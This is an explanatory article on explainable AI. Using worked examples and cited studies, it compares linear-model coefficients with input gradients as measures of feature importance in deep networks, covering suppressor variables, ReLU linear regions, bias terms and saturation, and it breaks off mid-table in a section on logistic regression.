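# Why input gradients fail as feature-importance measures in deep networks, and how far they resemble linear coefficients

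## What does a coefficient tell you about a linear model?

A machine-learning model takes a list of numbers that describe a case, called features, and returns a prediction. The features might be a worker's age and years of schooling, or the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. The research field called explainable AI develops methods for finding out which features a prediction depended on. Many of these methods produce an attribution, which is a list with one number per feature, meant to express how much that feature contributed to one prediction. For deep neural networks, the models behind current image-recognition and language software, one of the simplest candidates is the input gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. It is appealing because the same calculation in a linear model returns the model's coefficients. But even in a linear model, coefficients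 provide somewhat less information than people often assume.

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its coefficient (many papers say "weight"), and adds up the products together with a constant, the intercept:

score = intercept + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) write in *Gradients of Counterfactuals* that practitioners regularly inspect these coefficients to understand and debug their models. A 2017 post about the same research on the Unofficial Google Data Science blog, *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, describes the routine. The practitioner multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value in the case at hand, sorts the products by size, and checks the top of the list against common sense. If something looks odd, the model may have overfitted (learned accidents of its training data), the data may be biased,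 or some features may be correlated.

### Three meanings of importance

Suppose a linear model has two features and no intercept, with score = 3a + 0.02b. When a = 1 and b = 200, the score is 3 + 4 = 7. Feature a has the larger coefficient, but b contributes more to this score, so which feature matters more depends on which of these two quantities you compare.

In the model 3a + 0.02b, which feature matters more depends on the measure. The coefficient is the effect of a unit change, which is larger for a because one more unit adds 3 to the score, compared with 0.02 for b. A feature's contribution to a particular score is its coefficient times its value, and b contributed more to this score of 7, supplying 4 points to a's 3. A third measure is association with the target, or how closely a feature is related to the outcome the model predicts. Only data on actual cases can settle this, because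 b could be closely related, loosely related or unrelated to the outcome under the same formula.

Coefficients and contributions diverge largely because of units. Here is what happens to b when someone measures it on a different scale, while a keeps its coefficient of 3 and its contribution of 3:

| Unit for b | Coefficient of b | Value of b | Contribution of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| ones | 0.02 | 200 | 4 |
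| hundreds | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| thousands | 20 | 0.2 | 4 |

When b is measured in thousands, it has by far the larger coefficient, but the model's predictions don't change. A ranking of features by raw coefficients therefore depends partly on the units chosen.

The same thing happens in fitted models. In *Example*, Molnar fits a linear regression to the number of bicycles rented each day. The coefficient for temperature is 110.7 bicycles per degree, and the one for humidity is −17.4 per point. *Explain Individual Predictions* applies this model to a January day with a temperature of 1.6 degrees and a humidity of 51.8. Temperature contributed 177.6 bicycles to the prediction. Multiplying coefficient by value in the same way, humidity took away about 902, so it moved the prediction five times as far as temperature did, despite its much smaller coefficient.

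A common fix is to multiply each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation, which measures how much the feature varies from case to case. *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a guide from the developers of the Python library scikit-learn, does this for a model of the logarithm of hourly wages, using data on 534 workers from a 1985 survey. The largest raw coefficient in magnitude is −0.117, for not being in a union, while the coefficient for years of experience is 0.035. But union membership is either 0 or 1, while experience ranges from 0 to 55 years, and after rescaling, experience, age and education have the largest coefficients. A rescaled coefficient is the effect of a typical change in the feature, which is a sensible measure, but it depends on who was in the survey as well as on the model.

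In *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, Rousseeuw (2024) doubts whether readers of an ordinary regression formula can easily see which terms have the largest effect, and proposes a plot to help them.

### What makes linear coefficients convenient

Still, a linear coefficient is a remarkably well-behaved number. The 3 in front of a applies to every case, whether a is 1 or 50 and whatever b happens to be. It also holds for changes of any size: raising a by 0.001 raises the score by 0.003, and raising a by 1,000 raises it by 3,000. Because of this, a question about a tiny nudge and a question about removing the feature altogether have answers that follow from the same number. Setting b to zero lowers the score by exactly 4, which is b's contribution, so a sceptic can check the bookkeeping by experiment. (Researchers call an experiment that removes or replaces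 features an ablation.)

The contributions and the intercept also add up exactly to the score, as 3 + 4 = 7 does in the example, so people can speak of b's "share" of a prediction. If the effect of a depended on the value of b, as in a model with an a × b term, the two features would jointly produce part of the score, and someone would have to decide how to split it.

### Correlated features

All of these properties concern the formula. Reading the coefficients as facts about the data causes problems, because a coefficient describes how the model's output changes when one feature changes and the others stay fixed, which may never happen in the data.

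Suppose b is exactly 200 times a in every training case. Then 3a + 0.02b gives the same predictions as 7a, as 0.035b, and as −a + 0.04b. The coefficient of a can be 3, 7, 0 or −1, and more data of this kind cannot determine which to choose. Real correlations are rarely perfect, so fitting the model does produce a single answer, but a slightly different sample may produce a very different one.

In the wage model, for example, the coefficient for age is negative (−0.031), even though wages in the raw data rise with age. scikit-learn's developers refitted the model 25 times, each time leaving out a fifth of the workers, and found that when the coefficient for experience was positive, the one for age was negative, and vice versa. When they dropped age from the model, the coefficient for experience varied much less across fits.

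The guide's table of workers suggests why. For each of the five workers listed, age equals years of education plus years of experience plus six, and the averages over all 534 workers nearly satisfy the same equation. So adding any amount to the age coefficient, subtracting the same amount from the education and experience coefficients, and adjusting the intercept would barely change the predictions. The age coefficient is usually read as describing "one more year of age with education and experience held fixed", but these data contain hardly any workers who differ in that way. For someone debugging the model, the odd sign is therefore poor evidence of a fault, since the predictions may be fine.

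### Suppressors

Correlation among features can make coefficients unstable. It can also give a large, stable and correct coefficient to a feature that carries no information about the target.

The standard example comes from brain imaging, where researchers train a linear classifier to recognise an experimental condition from recordings and then look for the recording channels with large coefficients. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, imagine two channels. Channel x₁ records the brain signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, so x₁ = signal + noise. Channel x₂ records the heartbeat alone, so x₂ = noise. Subtracting one from the other recovers the signal perfectly:

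x₁ − x₂ = (signal + noise) − noise = signal

The best coefficients are therefore (1, −1), equal in size. A researcher who used them to locate the signal would conclude that both channels contain it, but x₂ contains none. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor, meaning that it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another feature, without being predictive itself.

A channel that looks useless on its own can even get the larger coefficient. In a second example from the same paper, the average of x₁, but not of x₂, differs between the two conditions, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. Alone, x₁ has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition and x₂ has 0.04. The best linear combination has a correlation of 0.92 and puts twice as much weight on x₂ as on x₁.

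The formula 3a + 0.02b could also be a case of this. Suppose the target y is unrelated to b, and the instrument that measures a returns (y − 0.02b)/3. Then 3a + 0.02b equals y exactly, and the model is perfect. When a = 1 and b = 200, b still contributes 4 of the 7 points. But knowing b alone would not help anyone predict y. The 4 points only offset the 4 that b removed from 3a.

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing the coefficients with activation patterns. A feature's activation pattern value is its covariance with the model's output, which measures how far the two rise and fall together in the data. For the heartbeat channels, x₁ gets a positive value and x₂ gets zero if the noise is unrelated to the signal. Patterns and coefficients can be read interchangeably only when the features are uncorrelated, which in their experience hardly ever happens in real brain recordings.

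In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), from Haufe's group in Berlin, examined what this implies for explanation methods in general. They built artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels in which only pixels on the left side were related to the label, while a disturbance covered the upper left and upper right corners. They trained linear classifiers on 100 such data sets and applied many explanation methods. Even when the classifiers were almost perfectly accurate, most methods, including the plain coefficients, the gradient, and LIME and SHAP (averaged over many images), gave substantial importance to the upper right corner. Some scored that corner well above the lower left, where the signal appeared without any disturbance. The activation pattern and a network version of it did best.

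Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, replaced the simulations with algebra for a problem with two features, an informative one (x₁) and a suppressor (x₂). The suppressor's coefficient is −c × s₁/s₂ times the informative feature's, where c is the correlation between the noise in the two features and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of that noise. If c = 0.5 and the noise is three times as large in x₁ as in x₂, the suppressor's coefficient is 1.5 times as large as the informative feature's, with the opposite sign. The paper also shows that deleting the suppressor makes the predictions worse whenever c is not zero, so an ablation test would confirm that x₂ is important.

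*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that, for most purposes, it is a mistake to highlight a feature that isn't associated with the target. People use explanations to check a model against expert knowledge, to make discoveries, or to choose something to intervene on, and in each case they assume that a highlighted feature is associated with the target. Suppose a hospital model predicts an illness that is equally common in both sexes, using a blood marker whose baseline differs by sex. The model might use sex to subtract that baseline. A doctor who saw the coefficient for sex could easily conclude that sex is a risk factor, and an auditor might conclude that the model discriminates, when the coefficient serves to remove the influence of sex from the marker.

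This seems right as a warning about drawing conclusions from coefficients, but it is less clear that the coefficient itself is wrong. If somebody unplugs the heartbeat sensor, the classifier's output will get worse, and the −1 on x₂ accurately describes that dependence. Wilming, Budding and colleagues accept that the features that influence a linear model's decisions are those with non-zero coefficients. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses "false positive" in its title for this kind of credit, but the term only fits if importance means association with the target. The constructed examples also don't show how often suppressors get large coefficients in practice. They do show that an attribution method for deep networks will give credit to suppressors if it returns the coefficients whenever the model is linear, however well it handles everything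 else.

### The parts of a network

A deep network is a stack of layers. Each layer computes many weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below, as a linear model would, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The most common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without non-linear functions, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single linear model, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

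A classification network ends with one score per class, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so class k has probability exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). If there are only two classes, with logits 7 and 5, their probabilities are about 0.88 and 0.12. Adding 10 to both logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference between the logits.

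The gradient of an output is the list of its partial derivatives, one per feature. Each partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes as that feature increases very slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient of 3a + 0.02b is (3, 0.02) at every input. A network's gradient generally varies from input to input, and anyone reporting it has to state whether the output is a logit or a probability.

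Software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output backwards. For example, a small network might have two ReLU units, h₁ = ReLU(3a + 0.02b − 5) and h₂ = ReLU(a − 0.01b), and output 2h₁ + h₂. At a = 1 and b = 200, the forward pass gives h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so the output is 4. The backward pass starts with the output's slopes with respect to h₁ and h₂, which are 2 and 1. It multiplies each by the slope of that unit's ReLU, which is 1 for h₁ because the ReLU's input is positive and 0 for h₂ because its input is negative. Only h₁ contributes to the gradient with respect to a and b, which is 2 × (3, 0.02) = (6, 0.04).

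One such pass gives the derivatives for all features. Sundararajan and colleagues study a 22-layer image classifier, codenamed Inception, whose input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers. Estimating the derivatives by nudging each number separately would take 150,528 extra runs.

Contributions also require a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. In coefficient times value, the baseline is zero, usually by default. More generally, a feature's contribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the baseline value. If the normal value of b is 180 and we use that as the baseline, b = 200 contributes 0.4 to the score instead of 4, and a becomes the bigger contributor. The January temperature that added 177.6 bicycles would add about 2,146 if the same model used Fahrenheit, because zero Fahrenheit is much colder than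 zero Celsius. The intercept would be correspondingly lower. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-black image as the baseline, to which Inception gives a score near zero for the class in question.

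## Why is the input gradient treated as a deep network's coefficients?

The gradient of a linear model f(x) = w·x + b (where w·x = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) is w, and people often cite this to justify treating a deep network's input gradient as its coefficients. This is a weak reason on its own, because many other calculations also give w, such as raising each feature in turn by 1,000 and dividing the change in output by 1,000. In a deep network these calculations can all give different answers, and the reason to prefer the gradient comes from calculus.

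### The best linear model around an input

Suppose f is smooth, x is the input that someone wants to explain, and d is a small change to it. The first-order Taylor expansion approximates the new output using the gradient g at x:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + gₙdₙ

For an input z near x, the first-order approximation of the network's output f(z) is g·z + b, where g is the gradient of f at x and b = f(x) − g·x is a constant. This is a linear model whose coefficients are the entries of the gradient.

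A product of two features makes a simple test, because no linear model fits it everywhere. Let f = x₁x₂. At (3, 2) the output is 6 and the gradient is (2, 3), so the local model is 2x₁ + 3x₂ − 6. Here is how it does when both features increase by the same step:

| Step | True output | Local model | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 6.51 | 6.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 6.0501 | 6.05 | 0.0001 |

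When the step gets ten times smaller, the error gets a hundred times smaller. No other coefficients do this for steps in every direction. If we replaced (2, 3) with (2, 2) and kept the output at (3, 2) correct, a step of 0.01 in the second input would produce an error of about 0.01.

The analogy between gradients and linear coefficients is strongest locally. Near any input, a smooth network behaves almost like a linear model, and the gradient is the only vector that can serve as that model's coefficients. Computing the gradient also requires no choice of baseline or neighbourhood size.

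### Where the analogy comes from

Economists read derivatives this way long before deep learning. In a logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability p, a feature's effect on p varies from case to case, so econometricians report the derivative of p with respect to the feature and call it a marginal effect. For a feature with coefficient w, the marginal effect is w × p × (1 − p). A coefficient of 3 gives a marginal effect of 0.75 when p = 0.5 and about 0.32 when p = 0.88.

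*Deep Fundamental Factor Models* (Dixon and Polson, 2020) uses neural networks to predict stock returns from company characteristics. It measures the importance of each characteristic by the partial derivative of the prediction with respect to that characteristic, because asset managers already read regression coefficients as sensitivities. If the network has no hidden layers, the method returns the ordinary regression coefficients.

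*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, by Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), was an early proposal in machine learning to explain single predictions with gradients. Most methods at the time ranked features for a whole data set. Baehrens and colleagues mention one exception, work on neural networks by Lemaire and Féraud, who moved one input variable at a time and measured how the output changed for a particular case. Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of the predicted class probability, which they called an "explanation vector".

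Their main test used a Gaussian process classifier, which gives smooth probabilities but is not a deep network. They trained it on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA. The features were counts of 142 molecular substructures. They computed gradients for 4,512 other compounds and compared them with what chemists knew. Of ten substructures known to make compounds mutagenic, nine had mostly positive gradients and ranked near the top of the 142 features by average gradient. Five substructures known to have the opposite effect ranked almost at the bottom, with an average rank of 138.

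The gradient was positive for most compounds containing epoxides, one of the ten harmful substructures. It was just below zero for steroids containing them, which agrees with an earlier finding that epoxides aren't harmful in steroids. A linear model with one coefficient for epoxides could not represent both facts. The gradient's variation from case to case seems like a defect if you want a coefficient, but it also makes the gradient useful for models that treat different cases differently.

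The chemical evidence supports both the model and the method, and it's hard to separate the two. It also goes slightly beyond the Taylor argument, which covers only small changes. A molecule can't gain a fraction of an epoxide, so reading the gradient as the effect of adding one assumes that the model stays roughly linear over a whole unit.

### Saliency maps

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman applied the argument to deep image classifiers. They start with a linear class score, w·I + b for an image I, and say it is easy to see that the size of each coefficient defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is not linear, so they approximate it with a first-order Taylor expansion around the image. The gradient supplies the expansion's coefficients, and they rank the pixels by its size. For colour images, they give each pixel the largest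 absolute gradient among its three colour channels. The result is a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels have the largest gradients.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* also interprets the map as showing which pixels "need to be changed the least to affect the class score the most". This matches the meaning of a linear coefficient as the change in the score per unit change in the input. It is a more careful interpretation than the claim about importance, because even in a linear model a pixel with value zero contributes nothing to the score, however large its coefficient.

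As evidence, Simonyan and colleagues used the maps to find objects. They took the pixels with the largest gradients as a rough guess at the object and those with the smallest as background, then used a colour-segmentation algorithm to fill in the rest. The method had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 competition. The winner had 29.9%, but their own entry from the year before, trained with full supervision for the task, had 50.0%. This is a good result for a network trained only on image labels. It shows that large gradients tend to fall on or near the object, but not that the score depended on those pixels more than on others.

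Baehrens and colleagues differentiate a probability, while Simonyan and colleagues differentiate a logit, and the choice can change which features look important. With two classes, the gradient of the first class's probability p is

p × (1 − p) × (gradient of its logit − gradient of the other logit)

If a feature raises both logits of a dog-versus-wolf classifier by 3 per unit, its gradient is 3 for each logit and zero for the probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred logits because a class can gain probability just because other classes lose score. Using the logit makes sense for finding what counts as evidence for "dog" by itself, but the difference between the two logits is more relevant to why the network chose "dog" over "wolf".

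Critics of the comparison with coefficients make it most explicitly. Sundararajan and colleagues called gradients the "natural analog" of coefficients in 2016 to show how they fail. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) restated the analogy in terms of contributions. They call gradient times feature value, the counterpart of coefficient times feature value, "a reasonable starting point" for an attribution method, but object that the output can be flat around the input, so that a decisive feature gets a gradient of zero. Ranking pixels by gradient only requires the gradient to be accurate for small changes, but gradient times input uses it to account for the whole output, which Taylor's theorem does not guarantee.

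### ReLU networks are exactly linear in pieces

For a curved function, the local model is exact only at the input itself. In a ReLU network it is usually exact for a whole neighbourhood. As long as no ReLU switches on or off (that is, none of their inputs changes sign), the network only computes weighted sums of weighted sums and adds constants. A set of inputs on which this holds is a linear region, and inside it

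f(x) = w(x)·x + b(x)

where w(x) is the gradient, and neither w(x) nor b(x) changes within the region.

Take a network with two units, h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 3), and the output f = 2h₁ − h₂. At (2, 0), h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 0, so the output is 4. Only h₁ is on, and the network computes 2(x₁ − x₂), so the gradient is (2, −2) and the constant is 0. At (4, 0), h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 1, so the output is 7. Now both units are on, and the network computes

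2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 3) = x₁ − 3x₂ + 3

The gradient is (1, −3) and the constant is 3. The two lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 3 divide all possible inputs into four regions:

| Region | Units on | Gradient | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ < 3 | h₁ | (2, −2) | 0 |
| x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 3 | h₁ and h₂ | (1, −3) | 3 |
| x₁ < x₂ and x₁ + x₂ < 3 | none | (0, 0) | 0 |
| x₁ < x₂ and x₁ + x₂ > 3 | h₂ | (−1, −1) | 3 |

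Deeper networks work the same way. *Generating Attribution Maps with Disentangled Masked Backpropagation* (2021) gives the general formula. w(x) is the product of the layers' weight matrices after the entries that belong to inactive units are set to zero. b(x) is the sum of the layers' biases (the constants inside the units, such as the −3 in h₂), with each layer's biases first multiplied by the remaining weights of the layers above.

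This makes the analogy look much better, because inside a region the gradient is the list of coefficients of the linear model that the network itself computes. But the coefficients jump at the boundaries between regions, and in trained networks the boundaries can be very close together. Dixon and Polson took this as a reason to avoid ReLUs in the model they wanted to interpret. Although the best architecture in their tests used ReLUs, they switched to tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, to get derivatives that vary smoothly.

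### The constant depends on the input too

In a linear model, the intercept is the same for every case, so it can't explain why one case scores higher than another. The constant term b(x) can, because it depends on the input. In the example, b(x) is 0 at (2, 0), where h₂ is off. It is 3 at (4, 0), where h₂ is on and its bias of −3 is multiplied by −1 on the way to the output.

Gradient times input leaves this constant out. At (2, 0), the products are 2 × 2 = 4 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, which add up to the output of 4. At (4, 0), they are 1 × 4 = 4 and 0, but the output is 7. The two inputs get identical attributions, even though the change in x₁ alone raises the output by 3.

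Wang, Zhou and Bilmes (2019), in *Bias Also Matters*, measured how much the constant matters in trained image classifiers. For each test image they computed w(x)·x and b(x) for every class, and checked how often each part alone would have picked the correct class:

| Data set | Whole network | Only w(x)·x | Only b(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 90.9% | 71.5% | 62.2% |
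| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 66.8% | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 classes) | 94.7% | 76.1% | 24.6% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. The term b(x) depends on the pixel values only through which units are active, so the pattern of active units alone must carry a lot of information about the class.

The exact split between w·x and b should not be taken too seriously, because it depends on an arbitrary choice of zero point, as Fahrenheit and Celsius readings do. Suppose somebody re-codes the pixels by subtracting their average m, so that x = u + m, and adjusts the biases so that the network's predictions stay the same. Then w·x + b becomes w·u + (w·m + b), which moves w·m from the input term to the constant term. Under either coding, a single list of gradients is only part of the local model.

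The size of the effect also depends on the architecture. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) compares networks with different normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through a network. With two common types, BatchNorm and InstanceNorm, bias terms accounted for most of the gap between the top two classes' scores in some models. With LayerNorm they did not seem decisive, and with PositionNorm they narrowed the gap.

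### Full-gradients

One response is to report the intercept as well as the gradient. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) point out that a linear model with D features has D + 1 parameters, the coefficients and the intercept, while a map with one number per feature contains only D. They conclude that such a map cannot, in general, both stay constant within each linear region and contain enough information to recover the output.

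Their full-gradients therefore include the biases. For a ReLU network, the output is exactly

f(x) = g·x + Σ (derivative of f with respect to a bias) × (that bias)

At (4, 0) in the example, x₁ contributes 4, x₂ contributes 0, and the bias inside h₂ contributes (−1) × (−3) = 3, for a total of 7. At (2, 0) the bias contributes nothing because h₂ is off. The sum must also include "implicit" biases, such as the running averages stored in BatchNorm layers, which Srinivas and Fleuret found were often much larger than the ordinary bias parameters.

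The contributions now add up exactly to the output, but some of them come from components inside the network. "3 points came from the threshold of h₂" is not really an answer to how much each feature contributed. This is less of a problem in image networks, because many units respond to a particular patch of the image, so we can draw their contributions at that position. Srinivas and Fleuret add these drawings together to make a single map, called FullGrad. They first take absolute values and rescale each layer's drawings, so the finished map no longer adds up to the output.

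On the VGG-16 classifier, blacking out the pixels that FullGrad scored lowest changed the output less than blacking out those scored lowest by the other methods tested, including plain gradients. But the best way to process the saliency maps varied with the test and the data set. For example, taking absolute values made the results worse on a task where the sign of the evidence mattered.

Wang and colleagues try to divide the constant among the features. Starting from the output layer, their algorithm splits each unit's bias among the unit's inputs, combines each share with the biases of the layer below, and repeats this until the whole constant is assigned to features. The shares add up to b(x) exactly, but they depend on the rule for splitting a bias. The paper offers three rules, which produce different maps. In the example, someone has to choose how to split the 3 points between x₁ and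 x₂, because the network's formula doesn't determine the split.

### Networks without bias terms

It is simpler to build a network in which the constant is always zero. If a ReLU network has no biases, multiplying every feature by a positive number k multiplies every weighted sum by k, and because ReLU(kz) = k × ReLU(z), it multiplies the output by k as well:

f(kx) = k × f(x)

If f(kx) = k·f(x) for every k > 0, then differentiating both sides with respect to k gives g·x = f(x) by the chain rule, where g is the gradient of f at kx. At k = 1, g is the gradient at x itself, so multiplying each input feature by its gradient and summing the products gives the network's output.

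Removing the −3 from the example gives 2 ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂). At (4, 1) the output is 6 − 5 = 1 and the gradient is (1, −3). The contributions are 4 and −3, which add up to the output, 1.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as a repair, averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the difference between input and baseline. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) also point out in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that in a network without biases, the gradient is the same all along the line from zero to the input. A single gradient calculation therefore gives the same result as averaging many along that line.

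They trained three well-known image classifiers with and without biases. The table shows how often the correct class was among the top five guesses, and how far gradient times input was from integrated gradients (the average relative difference):

| Network | Top-5 accuracy, with → without biases | Difference, with → without biases |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% → 78.54% | 79.0% → 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% → 90.25% | 97.8% → 0.4% |
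| ResNet-50 | 92.56% → 91.12% | 93.8% → 0.0% |

For these networks, removing the biases lowers accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues warn that this may not hold for every network. They also warn that the method requires a baseline of zero, so it assigns little importance to features whose values are near zero.

Even when the contributions sum to the output, the individual contributions may not behave like those in a linear model. In the bias-free example at (4, 1), x₁ contributes 4, so in a linear model setting it to zero would lower the output from 1 to −3. The actual output at (0, 1) is −1, because removing x₁ turns off the unit that computes x₁ − x₂, which also changes the effect of x₂. Scaling every feature by the same positive factor, as when an image loses contrast, leaves the gradient unchanged, but changing the features relative to one another can change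 it.

### Networks as input-dependent linear maps

Many current architectures, transformers in particular, contain components that are not piecewise linear, so the gradient is no longer part of an exact formula for the output. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) argue that the analogy with coefficients leads to a quantity other than the gradient in these networks. They treat each layer as a linear map (plus a constant) that depends on the input. Chaining these maps gives a matrix W(x), and the row for a given output, which they call a pullback, plays the role of the coefficients.

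A single component shows the difference between the pullback and the gradient. SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, multiplies its input z by a gate s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which lies between 0 and 1. At z = 2, the gate is about 0.88 and the output is about 1.76. The pullback treats the gate as a fixed coefficient, so multiplying it by the input recovers the output, 0.88 × 2 = 1.76. The gradient is about 1.09 because it also includes the gate's increase with z, and multiplying it by the input gives 1.09 × 2 = 2.18, which is too large. But if z increases by 0.01, the output rises by about 0.0109, which matches the gradient, rather than the 0.0088 that a fixed gate would give.

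A linear coefficient both predicts the effect of small changes and accounts for the output. In a ReLU network, the gradient and the pullback are identical. With SiLU, attention or LayerNorm they generally differ, so anyone who wants "the coefficients" has to choose between the gradient, which predicts small changes, and the pullback, which accounts for the output. The pullback also depends on how we write the computation. For example, the product x₁x₂ is a linear function of x₁ with coefficient x₂, or of x₂ with coefficient x₁, and nothing in the function favours either description. The gradient is (x₂, x₁) however we write the product.

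Satkiewicz and colleagues replaced gradients with pullbacks in four explanation procedures, using 1,000 images and three networks, and the scores improved in 46 of 60 comparisons. This is weaker support for the idea than it sounds, because two of the networks are convolutional ReLU networks, where the exact pullback is the gradient. The version they tested on those two softens the on/off switches during the backward pass, so that units slightly below zero still count. Any improvement there must come from the softening, which also gives up the exact accounting that motivated pullbacks.

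### Which properties of a coefficient survive?

A linear model's coefficients are the same for every input, but a nonlinear model's gradient can vary between inputs. In the ReLU example, the gradient with respect to x₂ is −2 at (2, 0), −3 at (4, 0), and 0 at (0, 1). A practitioner who knows the gradient for one prediction may therefore know little about the next.

The contributions given by gradient times input also don't generally add up to the change in output. In the example, the output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 7 at (4, 0), but gradient times input accounts for only 4 of that increase. Removing the biases from a ReLU network makes the contributions add up to the full change from a zero baseline. But as the (4, 1) case showed, a feature's contribution can still differ from the change in output when that feature is removed.

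The unit-change reading survives for small changes. At (4, 0) the gradient for x₁ is 1, so here is what it predicts when x₁ moves and x₂ stays at 0:

| New value of x₁ | Output predicted from the gradient | Actual output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 4.1 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 |

The predictions are exact until x₁ drops below 3, where h₂ switches off. The gradient doesn't indicate where that happens. If the bias in h₂ were −3.99 instead of −3, the gradient at (4, 0) would still be (1, −3), but the predictions would start to fail once x₁ fell below 3.99.

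## How can a feature that decides the prediction have a zero gradient?

At (4, 0) in the ReLU example, the gradient predicted that removing x₁ would lower the output by 4, when it actually lowers it by 7. A gradient can also miss a feature's effect entirely. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that has one feature and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

| x | Input to the ReLU | Output | Gradient |
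|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

When x rises from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1. All of this change comes from x, the network's only feature. But at x = 2 the ReLU is off, and backpropagation multiplies by its slope of zero, so the gradient is zero. Gradient times input is also zero, because 2 × 0 = 0.

Researchers use the term "saturation" for this flattening of the output around an input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), which introduced the DeepLIFT attribution method, warned that gradient-based importance scores can mislead when the local gradient is zero.

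More elaborate processing of the gradient can't solve this. Suppose a network g ignores x and always outputs 1. For every x above 1, f also outputs 1, so at x = 2 the two networks have the same output, gradient and higher derivatives. A method that uses only this local information has to give x the same credit in both. The correct credit in g is zero, so a method that is right about g will also give x no credit in f, even though x raised f's output from 0 to 1.

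### The sensitivity axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues turned this complaint into a requirement called Sensitivity(a). If an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and the network's predictions for them differ, an attribution method must give that feature a non-zero attribution. They call this an axiom because they think every attribution method should satisfy it. The gradient violates it in the example because the baseline 0 and the input 2 get different predictions, but x gets an attribution of zero.

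A companion axiom, Sensitivity(b), requires an attribution of zero for any feature that the network's function doesn't depend on at all. The gradient always satisfies this axiom, so a non-zero gradient proves that the output depends on the feature. But the output can also depend on a feature whose gradient is zero.

*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which a feature can be irrelevant to a function. A feature is globally irrelevant if changing it never affects the output, locally irrelevant at an input if changing it has no effect anywhere in some neighbourhood of that input, and pointwise irrelevant at an input if its partial derivative there is zero. For suitably smooth functions, global irrelevance implies local irrelevance, which implies pointwise irrelevance, but neither converse holds. For example, x is locally irrelevant to f at 2 but not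 globally irrelevant.

A feature's gradient can also be zero at a peak, with no flat region around it. An appendix to *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a paper on neural networks in geoscience, gives the example sin(x₁) + cos(x₂). At (0, 0) the output is 1, and all of it comes from the cosine. But the cosine is at its peak there, so the gradient is (1, 0) and only x₁ gets credit. If the baseline is (0, π/2), where the output is 0, only x₂ differs from the input, yet it gets no credit, so the gradient violates the axiom again.

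The sensitivity axiom is weak because it only rules out an attribution of exactly zero. An attribution of 0.000001 would satisfy it, as would one with the wrong sign. It also doesn't cover inputs that differ from the baseline in several features, as inputs normally do. Completeness is stronger because it requires the attributions to add up to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. If only one feature differs, it must receive the whole difference. But when several features differ, completeness only guarantees that at least one of them gets a non-zero attribution, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) points out.

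### Why logistic regression doesn't have this problem

Logistic regression saturates too, and people have interpreted its coefficients for decades without much trouble. Suppose a model turns the score 3x₁ + x₂ into a probability p. The gradient of p consists of the two marginal effects, p(1 − p) × (3, 1):

| Score | p | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ |
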